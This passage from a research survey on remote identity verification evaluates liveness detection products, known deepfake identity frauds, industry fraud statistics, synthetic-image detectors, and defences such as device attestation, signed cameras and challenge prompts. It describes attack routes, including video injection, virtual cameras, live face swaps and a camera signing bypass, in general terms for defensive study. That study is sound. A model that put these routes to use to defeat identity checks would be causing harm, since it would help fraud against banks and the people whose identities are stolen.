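The PAD track tested six active and twelve passive products. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* gives figures for three of the best products.

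| Product | Type | Fakes passed (APCER) | Genuine users flagged (BPCER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | passive | 1.7% | under 0.5% |
| IDEMIA Public Security | active | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| PAD-A 2 (code name) | active | 0% | about 6% |

Aware announced that its active product had stopped every attack. The product is probably PAD-A 2, the only active product that met the goal for APCER. If so, it stopped every attack but flagged slightly more than the 5% of genuine users that DHS allowed.

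Eight of the 12 passive products met the threshold for genuine users, but only Paravision's met the threshold for attacks, while three of the six active products did. Many vendors seem to have tuned their products for convenience, which is a natural choice when customers notice rejected users at once but notice fraud much later or never. A product can therefore satisfy its buyers and still be easy to deceive.

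None of these results measures how often a product accepts a diffusion-generated sample. The PAD track covered photographs, displays and masks, according to Biometric Update's *Remote identity validation rally enters biometric PAD phase*. A generated face on a screen would have been in scope, but the track measured whether products detected the screen, not the origin of the picture on it. The nearest published figure is still from Zeng and colleagues, in whose study a commercial detector passed about 96% of synthetic identity cards at a threshold the researchers derived from those same cards.

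DHS has begun to fill this gap. In September 2026 it opened applications for new rounds of testing on document validation, selfie matching and attack detection, and for sharing deepfake data, according to a release carried by Newsroom America. The tests will include AI-generated identity documents and deepfakes (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). In October DHS set out the benchmarks, which use harder data than before, and said it planned to name vendors in the following round (Singal, 2026, *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*). Naming vendors would let a bank check the record of the product it uses, but it could also discourage weaker vendors from entering, which would make the market look better than it is.

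NIST cites a 45–50% loss of performance when deepfake detectors move from academic tests to real use, and is running its own evaluation of detectors with pictures of people who do not exist. If commercial products lose a similar amount, the DHS results on generated samples could be considerably worse than laboratory papers suggest.

### Bypassed apps and the role of generated images

In November 2026, researchers reported that each of the eight financial apps and five software kits they tested could be bypassed in at least one way. If the 13 products were a random sample of the market, this would suggest that at least 79% of all products have such a weakness, because a lower share would produce 13 out of 13 less than 5% of the time. But the results may not be independent, because apps often contain the same vendors' kits, and researchers may choose products they expect to be interesting.

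The finding does not establish that the attacks succeeded because of generated images. An app's software can accept data that no camera produced, in which case an old recording of the account holder might work as well as a generated one. Its models can also misclassify a generated face as live, or a flaw could let someone skip the face check entirely. A better detector would help only with the misclassified faces, while the other flaws require changes to the software.

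To separate these causes, testers would need to submit genuine footage of the account holder by the same route as the generated face, as a control. If both passed equally often, the route would be the weakness. If only the generated face passed, for instance because it could respond to a fresh prompt, the generator would be the cause. Counting products with "at least one bypass" doesn't separate the two. It also gives no success rate per attempt, so a bypass that works once in a hundred tries counts the same as one that always works.

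*Is AI outsmarting you?* (2026), by the American identity verification company Entrust, argues that deepfakes increasingly succeed mainly because they arrive through technical pathways that weaken or bypass the usual safeguards. It calls injection the main way of submitting them. Ingenium's evaluation of iProov fits this view, since the quality of the fakes stopped mattering once that route was blocked. Entrust has a commercial interest in the argument, because it recommends the kind of secure capture software that vendors like it supply. But the argument also fits the results of the iris competition, in which detectors easily caught printed eyes and missed many generated files.

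Image quality still matters where the route is open, because the sample must then match the right person and pass any PAD. A secure route would keep the output of template inversion and similar methods from reaching the matcher. A later section covers defences like this, which do not depend on how a sample looks.

### Frauds known to police and regulators

Three official accounts show criminals getting past, or trying to get past, identity checks in real services. The accounts differ a good deal in the information they give about the generator.

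In 2021, prosecutors in Shanghai described a case in which two people deceived the face check of a government tax system. They animated photographs of other people to make the faces appear to blink and nod, and used the identities to issue false invoices worth about 500 million yuan (US$76 million). The case shows that simple animation was enough to defeat a check that required movement, in a system in daily use. It is not evidence about diffusion models, which were not yet practical tools when the fraud took place.

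Hong Kong police reported a more relevant case in early 2024. Eight identity cards that their owners had reported lost were used for 90 loan applications and 54 bank account registrations between July and September 2023. The police said deepfakes imitating the people on the cards had deceived facial recognition programs at least 20 times. This shows synthetic faces passing both a matcher and whatever liveness check the lenders used. However, it is unclear whether a diffusion model generated them, because "deepfake" could also refer to a face swap or an animated photograph. The case also gives no success rate, since the police counted only the attempts that worked.

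In November 2024, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) alerted banks that financial institutions had been reporting more suspected deepfake media in frauds against them since 2023, often altered or invented identity documents. Criminals had opened accounts with identities that the institutions suspected were made with the help of generative AI. FinCEN noted that banks often discovered the fakes when they reviewed the account-opening documents again, which is good evidence that the original checks missed them. But the institutions were reporting suspicions, and an ordinary edited photograph can look as suspicious as a generated one.

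Police and prosecutors have little reason to identify the model behind a fake face. A fraud charge requires proof of deception and of who committed it, and it usually makes no legal difference whether the face came from a GAN or a diffusion model. Investigators also often recover images that have been compressed and resized, which removes much of the evidence of which model made them. Court records will therefore probably remain a poor source of information on generator types, even if diffusion models become the usual tool.

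Known cases also overrepresent careless criminals. The Hong Kong group used eight cards for 144 applications, a pattern that a bank or the police can notice without examining any images. Someone who used each stolen identity only once would not create that pattern.

### Industry counts and surveys

Vendors publish the largest numbers. Entrust states in its *2026 Identity Fraud Report* that about one in five biometric fraud attempts involves a deepfake and that injection attacks rose by about 40% in a year. Both figures describe attempts that Entrust's systems flagged, so they depend on what those systems detect as well as on what criminals do.

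Suppose fraudsters make 1,000 attempts, 200 with generated faces (deepfakes) and 800 with simpler fakes. A vendor's software catches 90% of the simpler fakes and half of the deepfakes. The vendor therefore counts 720 simpler fakes and 100 deepfakes, so deepfakes make up 12% of the fraud it detects. If the vendor then improves its software to catch 90% of the deepfakes too, it counts 180 of them, and their share rises to 20%. A press release could truthfully report an 80% increase in detected deepfakes, even though the fraudsters' attempts haven't changed.

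The same effect can hide a real increase. If generated faces improved so much that the software caught only a tenth of them, the vendor would report fewer deepfakes even as the problem got worse. Repeated attempts also distort the count, because one fraudster who tries fifty times may be counted fifty times. A vendor's customers are not typical either, since companies with serious fraud problems are more likely to pay for protection.

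Entrust's chart shows the rate of suspected injection attacks jumping in late 2023 and 2024, then leveling off through 2025. Its 40% figure could still be correct if the total number of identity checks grew, or if the 40% refers to a period that includes the jump. But a steady rate does not support the impression that the threat keeps accelerating. Some of the suspected attacks may also be false alarms triggered by harmless but unusual devices.

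Entrust also writes that, in controlled deployments, active liveness checks with random prompts can keep successful fraud well below 0.1% of attempts. However, a company can count only the successful frauds that somebody later discovered. Entrust's paper also equates BPCER with the rate of missed fraud, whereas under the ISO standard APCER measures missed attacks and BPCER measures genuine users wrongly flagged. Anyone comparing the paper's figures with laboratory results has to check which error they describe.

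The term "deepfake" causes a similar problem. Entrust uses it for face swaps over a real head in a video, selfies animated from one photograph, and entirely generated faces that belong to nobody. A swap or an animated selfie can impersonate an account holder. An entirely generated face matches no existing account, except by chance, but it may help a fraudster open a new account with a forged document that shows the same face. These attacks threaten different parts of a system, so an increase in one might not require any change to the defences against another.

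Surveys of businesses use the term even more broadly. InsiderPH's *iProov warns deepfake surge makes identity the new security edge* (2026) repeats a figure that iProov took from the research firm Gartner, that 62% of organisations faced deepfake incidents in the past year. An incident could be a phone call to an accounts clerk in a cloned voice, which no learned authenticator examines. In the best-known Hong Kong case, the only check that failed was likewise an employee's judgment. The employee paid out about US$25 million after a video call with what appeared to be senior colleagues.

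The 62% is also a share of organisations, so a bank that stopped one clumsy fake counts the same as a bank that lost money to hundreds of convincing ones. Respondents can report only incidents that they noticed and recognised as deepfakes, and some probably apply the word to any suspicious picture. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower.

In September 2026, the identity verification company Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo published a Digital Taxonomy of Fraud. According to Singal (2026), in *Beyond 'deepfake'*, it is meant to give the industry a common language for describing selfie fraud. Agreed categories would let vendors' counts be combined or compared, which is hardly possible now. Persona sells fraud prevention, so its customers' problems probably influenced the categories. The university's involvement and open publication make it easier for others to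 object to them.

A shared vocabulary would help most if companies also recorded whether a sample entered through the camera or the data path, and whether it passed the checks before someone caught it. Those records would distinguish software failures from failures to recognise a generated image. The type of generator will be harder to record because a bank analyst usually has only the submitted picture, and identifying a diffusion model from that depends on detectors whose reliability with new generators is uncertain.

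## Experiments on detecting synthetic samples

A detector that examines only the sample has to decide whether a sensor captured the real person or object. Researchers have built such detectors in four main ways. Some train a classifier on the traces that generators leave in images. Some train a model on genuine samples only and flag whatever it cannot reproduce well. Some adapt a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a huge general collection of images. Others add synthetic attacks to the training data. Most of these detectors do well on fakes like the ones they trained on. But fraudsters choose their own generators and phones, so experiments are more informative when they use generators, cameras and datasets that were absent from training.

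### Classifiers that look for generator traces

Many image generators produce the finished picture by enlarging a smaller grid of numbers, which leaves faint regularities among neighbouring pixels. The content of the picture hides them, so a trace-based classifier first removes most of the content. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, describe a recent example called MAFDNet. One of its filters shrinks the picture x to half its size, enlarges it again and subtracts the result from the original:

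r = x − Up(Down(x)).

Broad shapes and shading survive the shrinking and cancel out, so r contains mainly the finest detail. Other filters isolate texture, the difference between each pixel and the average of its neighbours, and the differences between the red, green and blue channels. A small neural network records how strong these responses are and how much they vary across the picture. A second branch splits the picture into coarse and fine wave patterns and measures their strength and alignment in 16 frequency bands and four directions. The final step combines these measurements into a probability that the picture is generated.

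Ding and colleagues tested detectors on 126,600 images from 26 generators from 2025 and 2026, and on the same number of real photographs of similar subjects. They first ran 15 published detectors as released. Eleven of these accepted at least 92% of the real photographs but missed at least 88% of the fakes. A different threshold would not have helped much, because average precision, which does not depend on the threshold, was at most 59.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

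They then retrained the detectors on 5% of the collection, which is about 240 fakes per generator, and tested them on the rest.

| Detector | Fakes missed, as released | Real photos flagged, as released | Fakes missed, retrained | Real photos flagged, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNND (2020) | 90.6% | 3.8% | 13.4% | 16.9% |
| AIDE (2025) | 99.9% | 0.7% | 11.8% | 13.9% |
| BSF (2026) | 99.9% | 0.1% | 24.2% | 63.5% |
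| LTD (2026) | 96.3% | 3.7% | 2.2% | 23.6% |
| MAFDNet (2026) | – | – | 12.7% | 10.3% |

After retraining, the six-year-old CNND was more accurate overall than four of the five earlier methods from 2026 in the comparison, so up-to-date training data seems to matter more than a new design. But the retrained detectors had seen all 26 generators, so the right-hand columns show results for a defender who already has samples from the attacker's model. MAFDNet, the most accurate in that test, missed one fake in eight and flagged one real photograph in ten as fake. The collection consists of general pictures of people, animals and landscapes, and a detector trained only on selfies from one app would have an easier job.

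### Detectors that learn only genuine samples

In *Unsupervised Fingerphoto Presentation Attack Detection With Diffusion Models*, Li, Ramachandra and colleagues (2024) built a detector for fingerphotos, the close-up phone pictures of a fingertip that some systems accept instead of a touch-sensor scan. They trained a diffusion model only on genuine fingerphotos, so they did not have to guess what future fakes would look like. To check a new picture, the software crops the centre of the fingertip and the diffusion model rebuilds it, starting from an intermediate, noisy stage instead of pure noise. Because the model has learned only real fingers, it should rebuild a real one accurately and a fake one badly.

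The software then compares the picture with its reconstruction and flags the picture if the two differ too much. To compare them, it passes both through a network trained to recognise objects and measures how much the network's internal responses differ. On one type of rubber fake, at the setting that missed 10% of fakes, this method wrongly flagged 6.3% of genuine fingers, while a pixel-by-pixel comparison flagged 14.1%.

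The fakes came from three collections, made at Clarkson University, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) and in Darmstadt. The table shows the share of genuine fingers the detector flagged as fake when it missed 10% of the fakes. Each range covers the different kinds of fake in a collection.

| Genuine pictures used in training | Clarkson fakes | NTNU prints and screens | Darmstadt fakes |
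|---|---|---|---|
| Clarkson | 3.6–12.9% | 83.0–95.9% | 0–9.7% |
| NTNU | 12.5–46.3% | 34.2–39.9% | 0.1–90.7% |
| Both | 12.5–40.2% | 24.7–31.4% | 0–29.9% |

The detector trained on Clarkson's pictures was about as good as guessing on NTNU's, since a detector that flagged 90% of all pictures at random would also miss 10% of the fakes and flag 90% of genuine fingers. Its low error rates on the Darmstadt fakes are weak evidence of generalisation, because that collection contains no genuine pictures and Li and colleagues used Clarkson's instead. The detector may have been picking up differences between the two laboratories' photographs. Training on both Clarkson's and NTNU's pictures improved the results on NTNU's fakes but worsened those on Clarkson's.

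Image quality caused some of the errors. Blurred fakes passed because their reconstructions were equally blurred. Some images of genuine fingers with glare failed because the diffusion model sharpened them, which increased the difference between the image and its reconstruction.

Li and colleagues did not test generated fingerphotos, and the method could be weak against them. A diffusion model tends to rebuild an image from another diffusion model more accurately than a real photograph, so some detectors of generated images flag those that the model rebuilds too well. A detector that treats accurate reconstruction as a sign of a real finger might therefore accept a diffusion-made finger more readily than a genuine one.

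Later one-class detectors for faces also use text descriptions. *SLIP* (2025) trains on live faces and uses text to simulate a face covered by an attacker's object, such as a print or mask. It outperformed earlier one-class methods on seven public datasets. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) also train only on real faces, and their software finds descriptions of unknown fakes that are plausible but as far as possible from real faces. They report the best generalisation to unfamiliar attacks across nine datasets. Reconstruction also remains in use. *Autoencoders for Open-Set Presentation Attack Detection* (George, Marcel and Rocha, 2026) applies autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, to unknown kinds of attack.

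### Foundation models adapted to the task

Public datasets for face PAD are small. The four most widely used, MSU-MFSD, CASIA-FASD, Replay-Attack and OULU-NPU, contain 35 to 55 people each. Detectors trained and tested on the same standard dataset can now reach almost zero error, as in *Face Presentation Attack Detection via Content-Adaptive Spatial Operators* (2026), but they may learn to recognize that dataset's cameras and rooms instead of the difference between skin and paper. A foundation model such as CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, has already learned general features of images, so it needs fewer new examples.

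Developers often adapt these models by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They leave the original table of weights W unchanged and add a small correction,

W′ = W + (α/r) · A · B,

where A has only r columns, B has only r rows, and α sets the strength of the correction. If W is a 768 × 768 table and r is 8, training adjusts about 12,000 numbers instead of about 590,000. With so few numbers to adjust, the model is less likely to memorise a small dataset.

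Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack Detection*, tested five ways of using such models on the four datasets. They set the threshold beforehand on separate development data and report the average of APCER and BPCER, which is 50% for guessing.

The simplest approach was to give a general-purpose model a picture and ask it for a score between 0 and 1. The best of 16 models had an average error of 31.1%. Results on one dataset did not predict results on another. InternVL3-8B, for example, had an error of 9.2% on CASIA-FASD and 47.3% on Replay-Attack.

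Training helped much more on familiar data than on unfamiliar data. The researchers trained a small classifier on the probabilities that InternVL3-8B gave to the answers "yes" and "no". Its error was 16.2% on the dataset it was trained on and 36.0% on other datasets. FoundPAD, an earlier detector that adapts CLIP with LoRA, had an error of 8.2% within a dataset and 32.6% across datasets.

*CPG-PAD* (2026) reports a much better result for a detector based on a model that links images and language. Trained on MSU-MFSD and Replay-Attack and tested on the other two datasets, the detector had an average error of 2.5%. The best competing method had an error of 5.6%, and six older methods had errors between 19.6% and 25.9%. In another experiment, the developers withheld one of 14 kinds of attack at a time. The detector's average error on the withheld kind was 1.0%, compared with 3.0% for a simpler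 version based on CLIP. At the threshold that missed 1% of attacks, the detector flagged 6.7% of genuine users and the simpler version flagged 11.1%.

Training on two datasets instead of one probably explains part of the gap between these two studies, and the choice of threshold may explain some of it too. Research on unfamiliar datasets often reports the error at the threshold that best suits the test data, whereas an operator has to choose a threshold before the fakes arrive. If a new camera shifts a detector's scores, the detector can make many errors at a threshold chosen beforehand, even if it still ranks attacks above genuine users almost perfectly.

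Foundation models are also not always the best choice for an unfamiliar attack. In *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) bought 28 stretchable masks printed with photographs of faces and collected 51,218 attack images of people and mannequins wearing them. They tested five existing PAD methods without retraining them. When people wore the masks, equal error rates ranged from 2.0% to 17.4%. FLIP, which is based on CLIP, scored 9.1%, while CF-PAD, a specialised method with no foundation model, scored 2.0%. The error rate of the worst method depended heavily on which three of four datasets it had trained on, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, so testing only one version could easily give a misleading impression of the method.

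### Detectors trained on synthetic attacks

A developer can generate pictures of prints and masks instead of making thousands of these objects by hand. In *FaceSpoofLDM*, Dörsch, Grimmer and colleagues (2026) trained a latent diffusion model on 94,571 images of artificial faces that other researchers had presented to cameras as prints, on screens or on T-shirts, together with unpresented artificial faces. Commercial software estimated the age, gender and ethnicity of each face. The researchers put these estimates and the type of attack into a standard sentence, which a text encoder turned into numbers that guided the denoising.

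The model followed the descriptions well for common attacks. For prints and screens, the commercial software detected the requested gender at least 96% of the time, and its age estimates differed from the requested age by about three years on average. For T-shirts, which had only 1,141 training images, the average age difference was almost ten years.

To find out whether the images improved detection, Dörsch and colleagues trained six PAD networks on three of the four public datasets and tested them on the fourth. They repeated the training with 3,240 generated attacks and 900 generated non-attack faces added. On average, the overall error fell slightly. The improvement was clearer at a strict threshold that missed only 1% of attacks, where the networks wrongly flagged noticeably fewer genuine users. Networks trained from scratch gained more than those that kept a foundation model's weights.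 Not every result improved. For example, one network did not improve on all measures when tested on OULU-NPU.

The experiment did not compare the generated images with the same number of additional real ones, so some of the gain may come from having more training data. The generated images were still a useful supplement, and they were cheap and raised fewer privacy problems than pictures of real people.

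However, the 900 non-attack images count as genuine in training, even though a diffusion model made them. The largest of the collections that trained FaceSpoofLDM does the same with 25,000 faces from a GAN. This makes sense if the detector's job is to recognise paper and screens, but it teaches the detector to accept generated faces that show no sign of either, which is how injected faces look. Dörsch and colleagues did not test whether their networks became more likely to accept such faces.

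Training on the kind of images the attacker uses, labelled as fake, has the opposite effect, as results from the 2023 iris competition showed for GAN images. The label developers give generated images therefore matters as much as how many they add.

### Generated faces and PAD built for prints and screens

Idiap's *GENPAI* project, which ran through 2024, aimed to measure how well current PAD handles generated faces. Its premise was that PAD research mostly used prints and screens showing real people and did not yet consider synthetic faces. The project planned to test PAD for mobile phones on faces from several generative models and compare its accuracy with that of injection attack detection. The project's page describes these aims but gives no results, so there is no GENPAI error rate to compare with the other experiments.

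The evidence that applies depends on how the generated face enters the system. A PAD model should detect a generated face on a phone screen about as well as it detects a photograph of a real person on the same screen, but an injected file has no screen to detect. The closest results for injected files come from the iris networks that had not trained on GAN images and from the commercial document detector, all of which missed most of the generated files they received. Neither experiment used faces, but both suggest that PAD gives little protection against generated files unless its developers train it to detect them.

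Researchers could run a direct test by showing generated faces on a screen and injecting the same faces as files, with real photographs as a control. They could then report the APCER of several products for each route at a fixed BPCER.

### New generators and pictures in circulation

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested three specialised detectors and three general-purpose models, without further training, on 10,866 AI-generated images from 2023 to 2025 and a similar number of authentic images. The AI-generated images were identified through Community Notes, the corrections that users write on X. The share of fakes the six systems caught fell each year, while their false alarm rates stayed fairly stable. An operator might not notice such a decline, because complaints from genuine users would not increase and the missed fakes would go unreported.

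*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) found a smaller decline among detectors trained on the same recent data. The table gives each detector's AUROC. The right-hand column covers generators released after December 2024, when the dataset used to choose each detector's final version became public.

| Detector | All 33 generators | 14 newest generators |
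|---|---|---|
| FOX | 0.961 | 0.934 |
| B-Free | 0.916 | 0.888 |
| DINO-MAC | 0.915 | 0.856 |
| RINE | 0.856 | 0.837 |
| SPAI | 0.822 | 0.825 |

The study introduces FOX, so FOX's lead may be partly due to better tuning. Still, these detectors kept most of their ability on new generators, unlike those Ding and colleagues tested as released. But a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 can have a high false alarm rate at a strict threshold.

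Images in circulation proved much harder to classify. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had spread online, often as evidence for claims about public events, and 638 genuine photographs of related subjects. They confirmed each label from a published investigation, a disclosure by the creator or similar evidence, and did not use a detector to choose the images. They then tested 24 detectors and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine photographs accepted, so guessing scores 50%.

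| Type of detector | Fakes caught | Genuine photos flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specialised image detectors | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| Six multimodal models trained for forensics | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
| Eight general-purpose multimodal models | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |

Each of the ten image detectors did worse on this collection than its average on eight others. One detector's balanced accuracy fell from an average of 95.0% to 60.6%. 37% of the fakes were classified as real by at least three quarters of all the detectors, so combining several detectors would still have missed many of those fakes.

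The general-purpose models did best partly because they could draw on facts about the world. One correctly rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire on the grounds that the sign had survived the wildfire. Such facts would not help with a selfie of an unknown customer. The collection also differs from a bank's data in that it includes small edits, which leave most of a photograph unchanged, and includes fakes only after someone has exposed them. Small edits are a real concern for documents, though. In one case Yu and colleagues describe, somebody removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard had been cleared.

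The best evidence that detectors can keep up with new generators comes from a system whose developers update it continually. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) tested it on 51,836 images, half of them from 21 generators. Balanced accuracy was at least 99% for 18 of the generators and 94.5% for Adobe's Firefly Image 2, one of the hardest. The developers say they had not tuned the system specifically for these generators. But several, such as FLUX and Imagen 3, are older than those in AIGI-26, so the system has had more time to learn the general style of such models.

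These findings are compatible because a detector that nobody updates becomes much less useful within a year or two, but can recover if it receives examples from new generators. Ding and colleagues needed only about 240 fakes per generator to greatly improve CNND, and *Fleet* (2026) proposes adapting detectors with just a few examples. This approach works best for public generators, because a defender can produce examples on the day of release. It is slower for private models, because a defender must first catch some of their images.

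### Compression, resizing and recapture

The traces in a generated file are mostly fine detail, which ordinary handling removes. If an app shrinks a picture to half its size and the server enlarges it again, MAFDNet's residual r will be close to zero almost everywhere, because the detail it measures is already gone. JPEG compression also discards fine detail and adds its own pattern of small blocks. Most of the detectors in Ding and colleagues' comparison take an input of only 224 × 224 pixels, so even a large, clean photograph must be shrunk or cropped first.

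Compression can also make a detector look better than it is. If all the genuine training pictures are JPEG files and all the fakes are not, the detector can learn to recognise JPEG compression instead of traces of the generator. To prevent this, Ding and colleagues re-saved every image in AIGI-26 as a JPEG and removed the metadata.

Yu and colleagues kept screenshots and compressed copies as they had circulated, so their results include the damage from this handling but do not show its effect separately. They did measure the effect of cropping by removing the surrounding text and other material from 126 fakes. The share caught by the image detector AIDE rose from 11.9% to 34.9%, while the share caught by the general-purpose model GPT-5.6-sol fell from 61.9% to 34.1%, probably because captions and watermarks had helped it identify the fakes. A bank usually receives only the face or the document,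 so the figures for cropped pictures are closer to its situation.

They also trained two versions of one detector that differed only in input image size. The larger inputs, which keep more detail, mainly reduced false alarms. The version with inputs 336 pixels wide caught 20.5% of the fakes and flagged 8.6% of genuine photographs, while the 518-pixel version caught 22.8% and flagged 1.7%.

Recapture, which means photographing a printed or displayed picture, changes the detection problem more than compression does. The new camera blurs the generator's traces and adds its own noise, so a trace-based classifier may label the recaptured image an ordinary photograph. Recapture is also a known weakness of single-image morph detectors. But it adds the screen or paper texture that PAD is designed to detect. A system with both kinds of detector could catch both recaptured samples and those submitted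 digitally, provided each detector works at a threshold the operator can accept.

### How many alarms are real

Fakes are rare in most services, and this has a large effect on what an alarm means. Suppose that one check in 1,000 involves a fake, and that a detector has an APCER of 5% and a BPCER of 1%. A million checks then contain 1,000 fakes and 999,000 genuine samples. The detector catches 950 of the fakes and flags 9,990 genuine users. Only 950 of its 10,940 alarms, or 8.7%, are real. In general, if π is the share of checks that involve a fake,

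share of alarms that are real = π(1 − APCER) / [π(1 − APCER) + (1 − π) · BPCER].

The table applies the formula to other error rates, still with one fake per 1,000 checks. The last two rows use error rates from the benchmarks above, on the assumption that the detectors would have the same rates on a bank's data.

| Detector | Fakes caught | Genuine users flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
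| APCER 5%, BPCER 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| APCER 0%, BPCER 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9.1% |
| APCER 5%, BPCER 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash on WildAIGC-Bench | 600 | 15,684 | 3.7% |
| MAFDNet on AIGI-26 | 873 | 102,897 | 0.8% |

Catching every fake would barely raise the share of the first detector's alarms that are real, while a tenfold reduction in false alarms would raise it to about half. The frequency of fakes matters just as much. At one fake per 100 checks, 49% of the first detector's alarms would be real, so the same product could be worth its cost to a lender under heavy attack but a nuisance to a pension fund that is rarely attacked.

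An operator who rejected every flagged user would turn away more than ten genuine customers for each fake caught. Most would send flagged users to a second check. If that check had the same error rates as the first detector and made independent errors, about 100 genuine users and 900 fakes would still be flagged, so 90% of the remaining alarms would be correct. Two detectors that examine the same dim or heavily compressed selfie are unlikely to make independent errors, so the second check should use different evidence, such as the document's chip or a registered device.

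## Defences that do not depend on how the sample looks

Better generated pictures do not make it easier to forge a signature from a passport chip or a registered phone. Signatures made inside a camera, unpredictable prompts and limits on the number of tries also do not depend on spotting flaws in the image. But these defences make other assumptions, usually that the attacker does not control certain hardware or know a certain secret.

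### Attested phones and signed cameras

Trusted capture is meant to show that a sample came from a real sensor and reached the server unaltered. One widely used form is device attestation, which provides evidence about the phone and the app instead of the picture. With Apple's App Attest or Google's Play Integrity, a bank's server sends a challenge, and the phone returns a statement about the app and the operating system, signed with a key that never leaves the phone's secure hardware. The bank can then refuse a phone with a modified operating system. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) identifies the main limit of these services as measuring the app when it loads but not while it runs.

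According to *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2024), existing operating systems cannot verify that a video stream comes from a real camera, so fake video can be injected between the camera and the app. Besides rooted or jailbroken phones, Biometric Update lists desktop computers and tampering inside the app as routes for injection.

Attestation also identifies a program without showing how it behaves. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated photo-processing service. Two approved versions of a program passed the same checks and returned identical pictures for 27 photographs, but one secretly kept data from which the researchers could reconstruct its input almost exactly. The paper was about privacy, but the same limit applies to identity checks, because an approved app with a security flaw still passes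 attestation.

Many apps do not use the available protection. *KeyDroid* (2025) found that Android apps requested proof of hardware storage for only 0.98% of the keys they generated. A 2021 scan of 112,886 apps found five that requested such proof. These figures cover apps of every kind, and banking apps may do better.

A camera can also sign the picture itself. Jacobs (2026), in *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo*, describes Apple Reference Image, an optional mode in which the sensor signs the pixels before any software processes them. Husain and Nguyen write the signature as

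σ = Sign(sk, R ‖ h),

where sk is a private key that the sensor never releases, R is the raw picture and h is a short summary of the time and device information. If anyone changes a pixel afterwards, the signature no longer fits. Apple's servers check it, confirm that the sensor and the phone's security chip belong together, and turn the raw data into an ordinary picture with a signature of its own.

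The feature works only with the main rear camera, so it could in principle cover photographs of identity documents but not selfies taken with the front camera. A valid signature would show only that the sensor recorded light, which may have come from a generated face on a screen, so PAD would still be necessary. Apple also scores each picture on whether it has the expected characteristics of its camera hardware, and can revoke a single image or every image from one sensor.

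Camera makers already sell signing systems to photographers. Canon (2026) offers news organisations one based on C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a picture came from and how people have edited it. In September 2025, a user demonstrated how to bypass the authenticity check in Nikon's version by misusing one of the Z6 III camera's own functions, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon suspended the service and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued. The camera's software signed an image that it should not have signed, so the attack did not require breaking the signature.

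### Virtual cameras in web browsers

A website has less evidence to check than an app, and virtual cameras are easy to set up on a computer. A virtual camera is software that presents a file or an altered video as a camera feed. In *Virtual camera detection*, Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025) tested a check that does not analyse the picture. It requests changes to the camera's picture size and frame rate and measures the response. Physical cameras usually need time to adjust, while virtual cameras often change faster or report a change that did not happen.

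Researchers at the verification company Verigram trained their model on sessions from a pool of 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks, and tested it on a fifth of the pool.

| Virtual cameras passed | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

Kurmankhojayev and colleagues suggest using the check as a first screen that rarely troubles genuine users, but even the loosest setting rejects one in seven of them. At that setting, with one fake per 1,000 checks, only about 0.6% of alarms would be correct. The result at the strictest setting is also very uncertain, because a fifth of the attacks is about 560 sessions, and 0.1% of those is less than one session.

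The mix of devices in the data may have made detection easier than it would be in practice. Of the 234 sessions on Linux, 225 were attacks, while about 4% of sessions in Chrome on Android were. A model could therefore learn to recognise the type of device instead of the virtual camera, and would then wrongly flag genuine Linux users. The researchers report that a larger training set noticeably improved the results. They did not address injection that avoids virtual cameras, which they leave to other security measures.

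### Prompts that nobody could prepare for

A challenge-response check asks for an unpredictable movement, reaction to changing light or spoken phrase, which a recording cannot supply. But software that alters video live can transfer the attacker's movements to the victim's face, and text-to-speech software can produce any phrase in a cloned voice. The check then works only if the generator makes visible mistakes or responds late.

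Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*. Six volunteers each recorded 6 genuine sessions and 12 in which one of two public face-swap tools replaced their face live. In every session, the volunteer held still for two seconds and then performed five to nine random actions. A detector that had not been trained on either tool scored the video. The table gives its AUROC for individual actions.

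| Action | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Holding still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Facial expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turning or leaning the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covering part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Two actions at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Covering the face made detection worse than holding still did against tool B, perhaps because that tool can leave a hand in front of the face intact. This was the only difference from holding still that was clearly larger than chance, and with eight comparisons it might still be a fluke. An earlier study of 47 people found that such challenges visibly degraded fakes made in 2022, so a bank that chose its prompts from old tests could pick ones that no longer help.

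Averaging over all the actions in a session gave an AUROC of 0.988, compared with 0.878 for holding still. The researchers attribute the gain to the active part of the session as a whole, but some of it probably comes from having more video, because an average over six clips is less noisy than a score from one. A control in which people held still for just as long would show how much the movements themselves add.

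The complete system missed 2 of 72 attacks and rejected 4 of 36 genuine sessions. Firc and colleagues kept only sessions in which the person finished every action in time. Anyone who timed out would have failed, so the true miss rate may be lower and the true rate of rejecting genuine users higher. The rates are also rough because the volunteers were a small, fairly uniform group.

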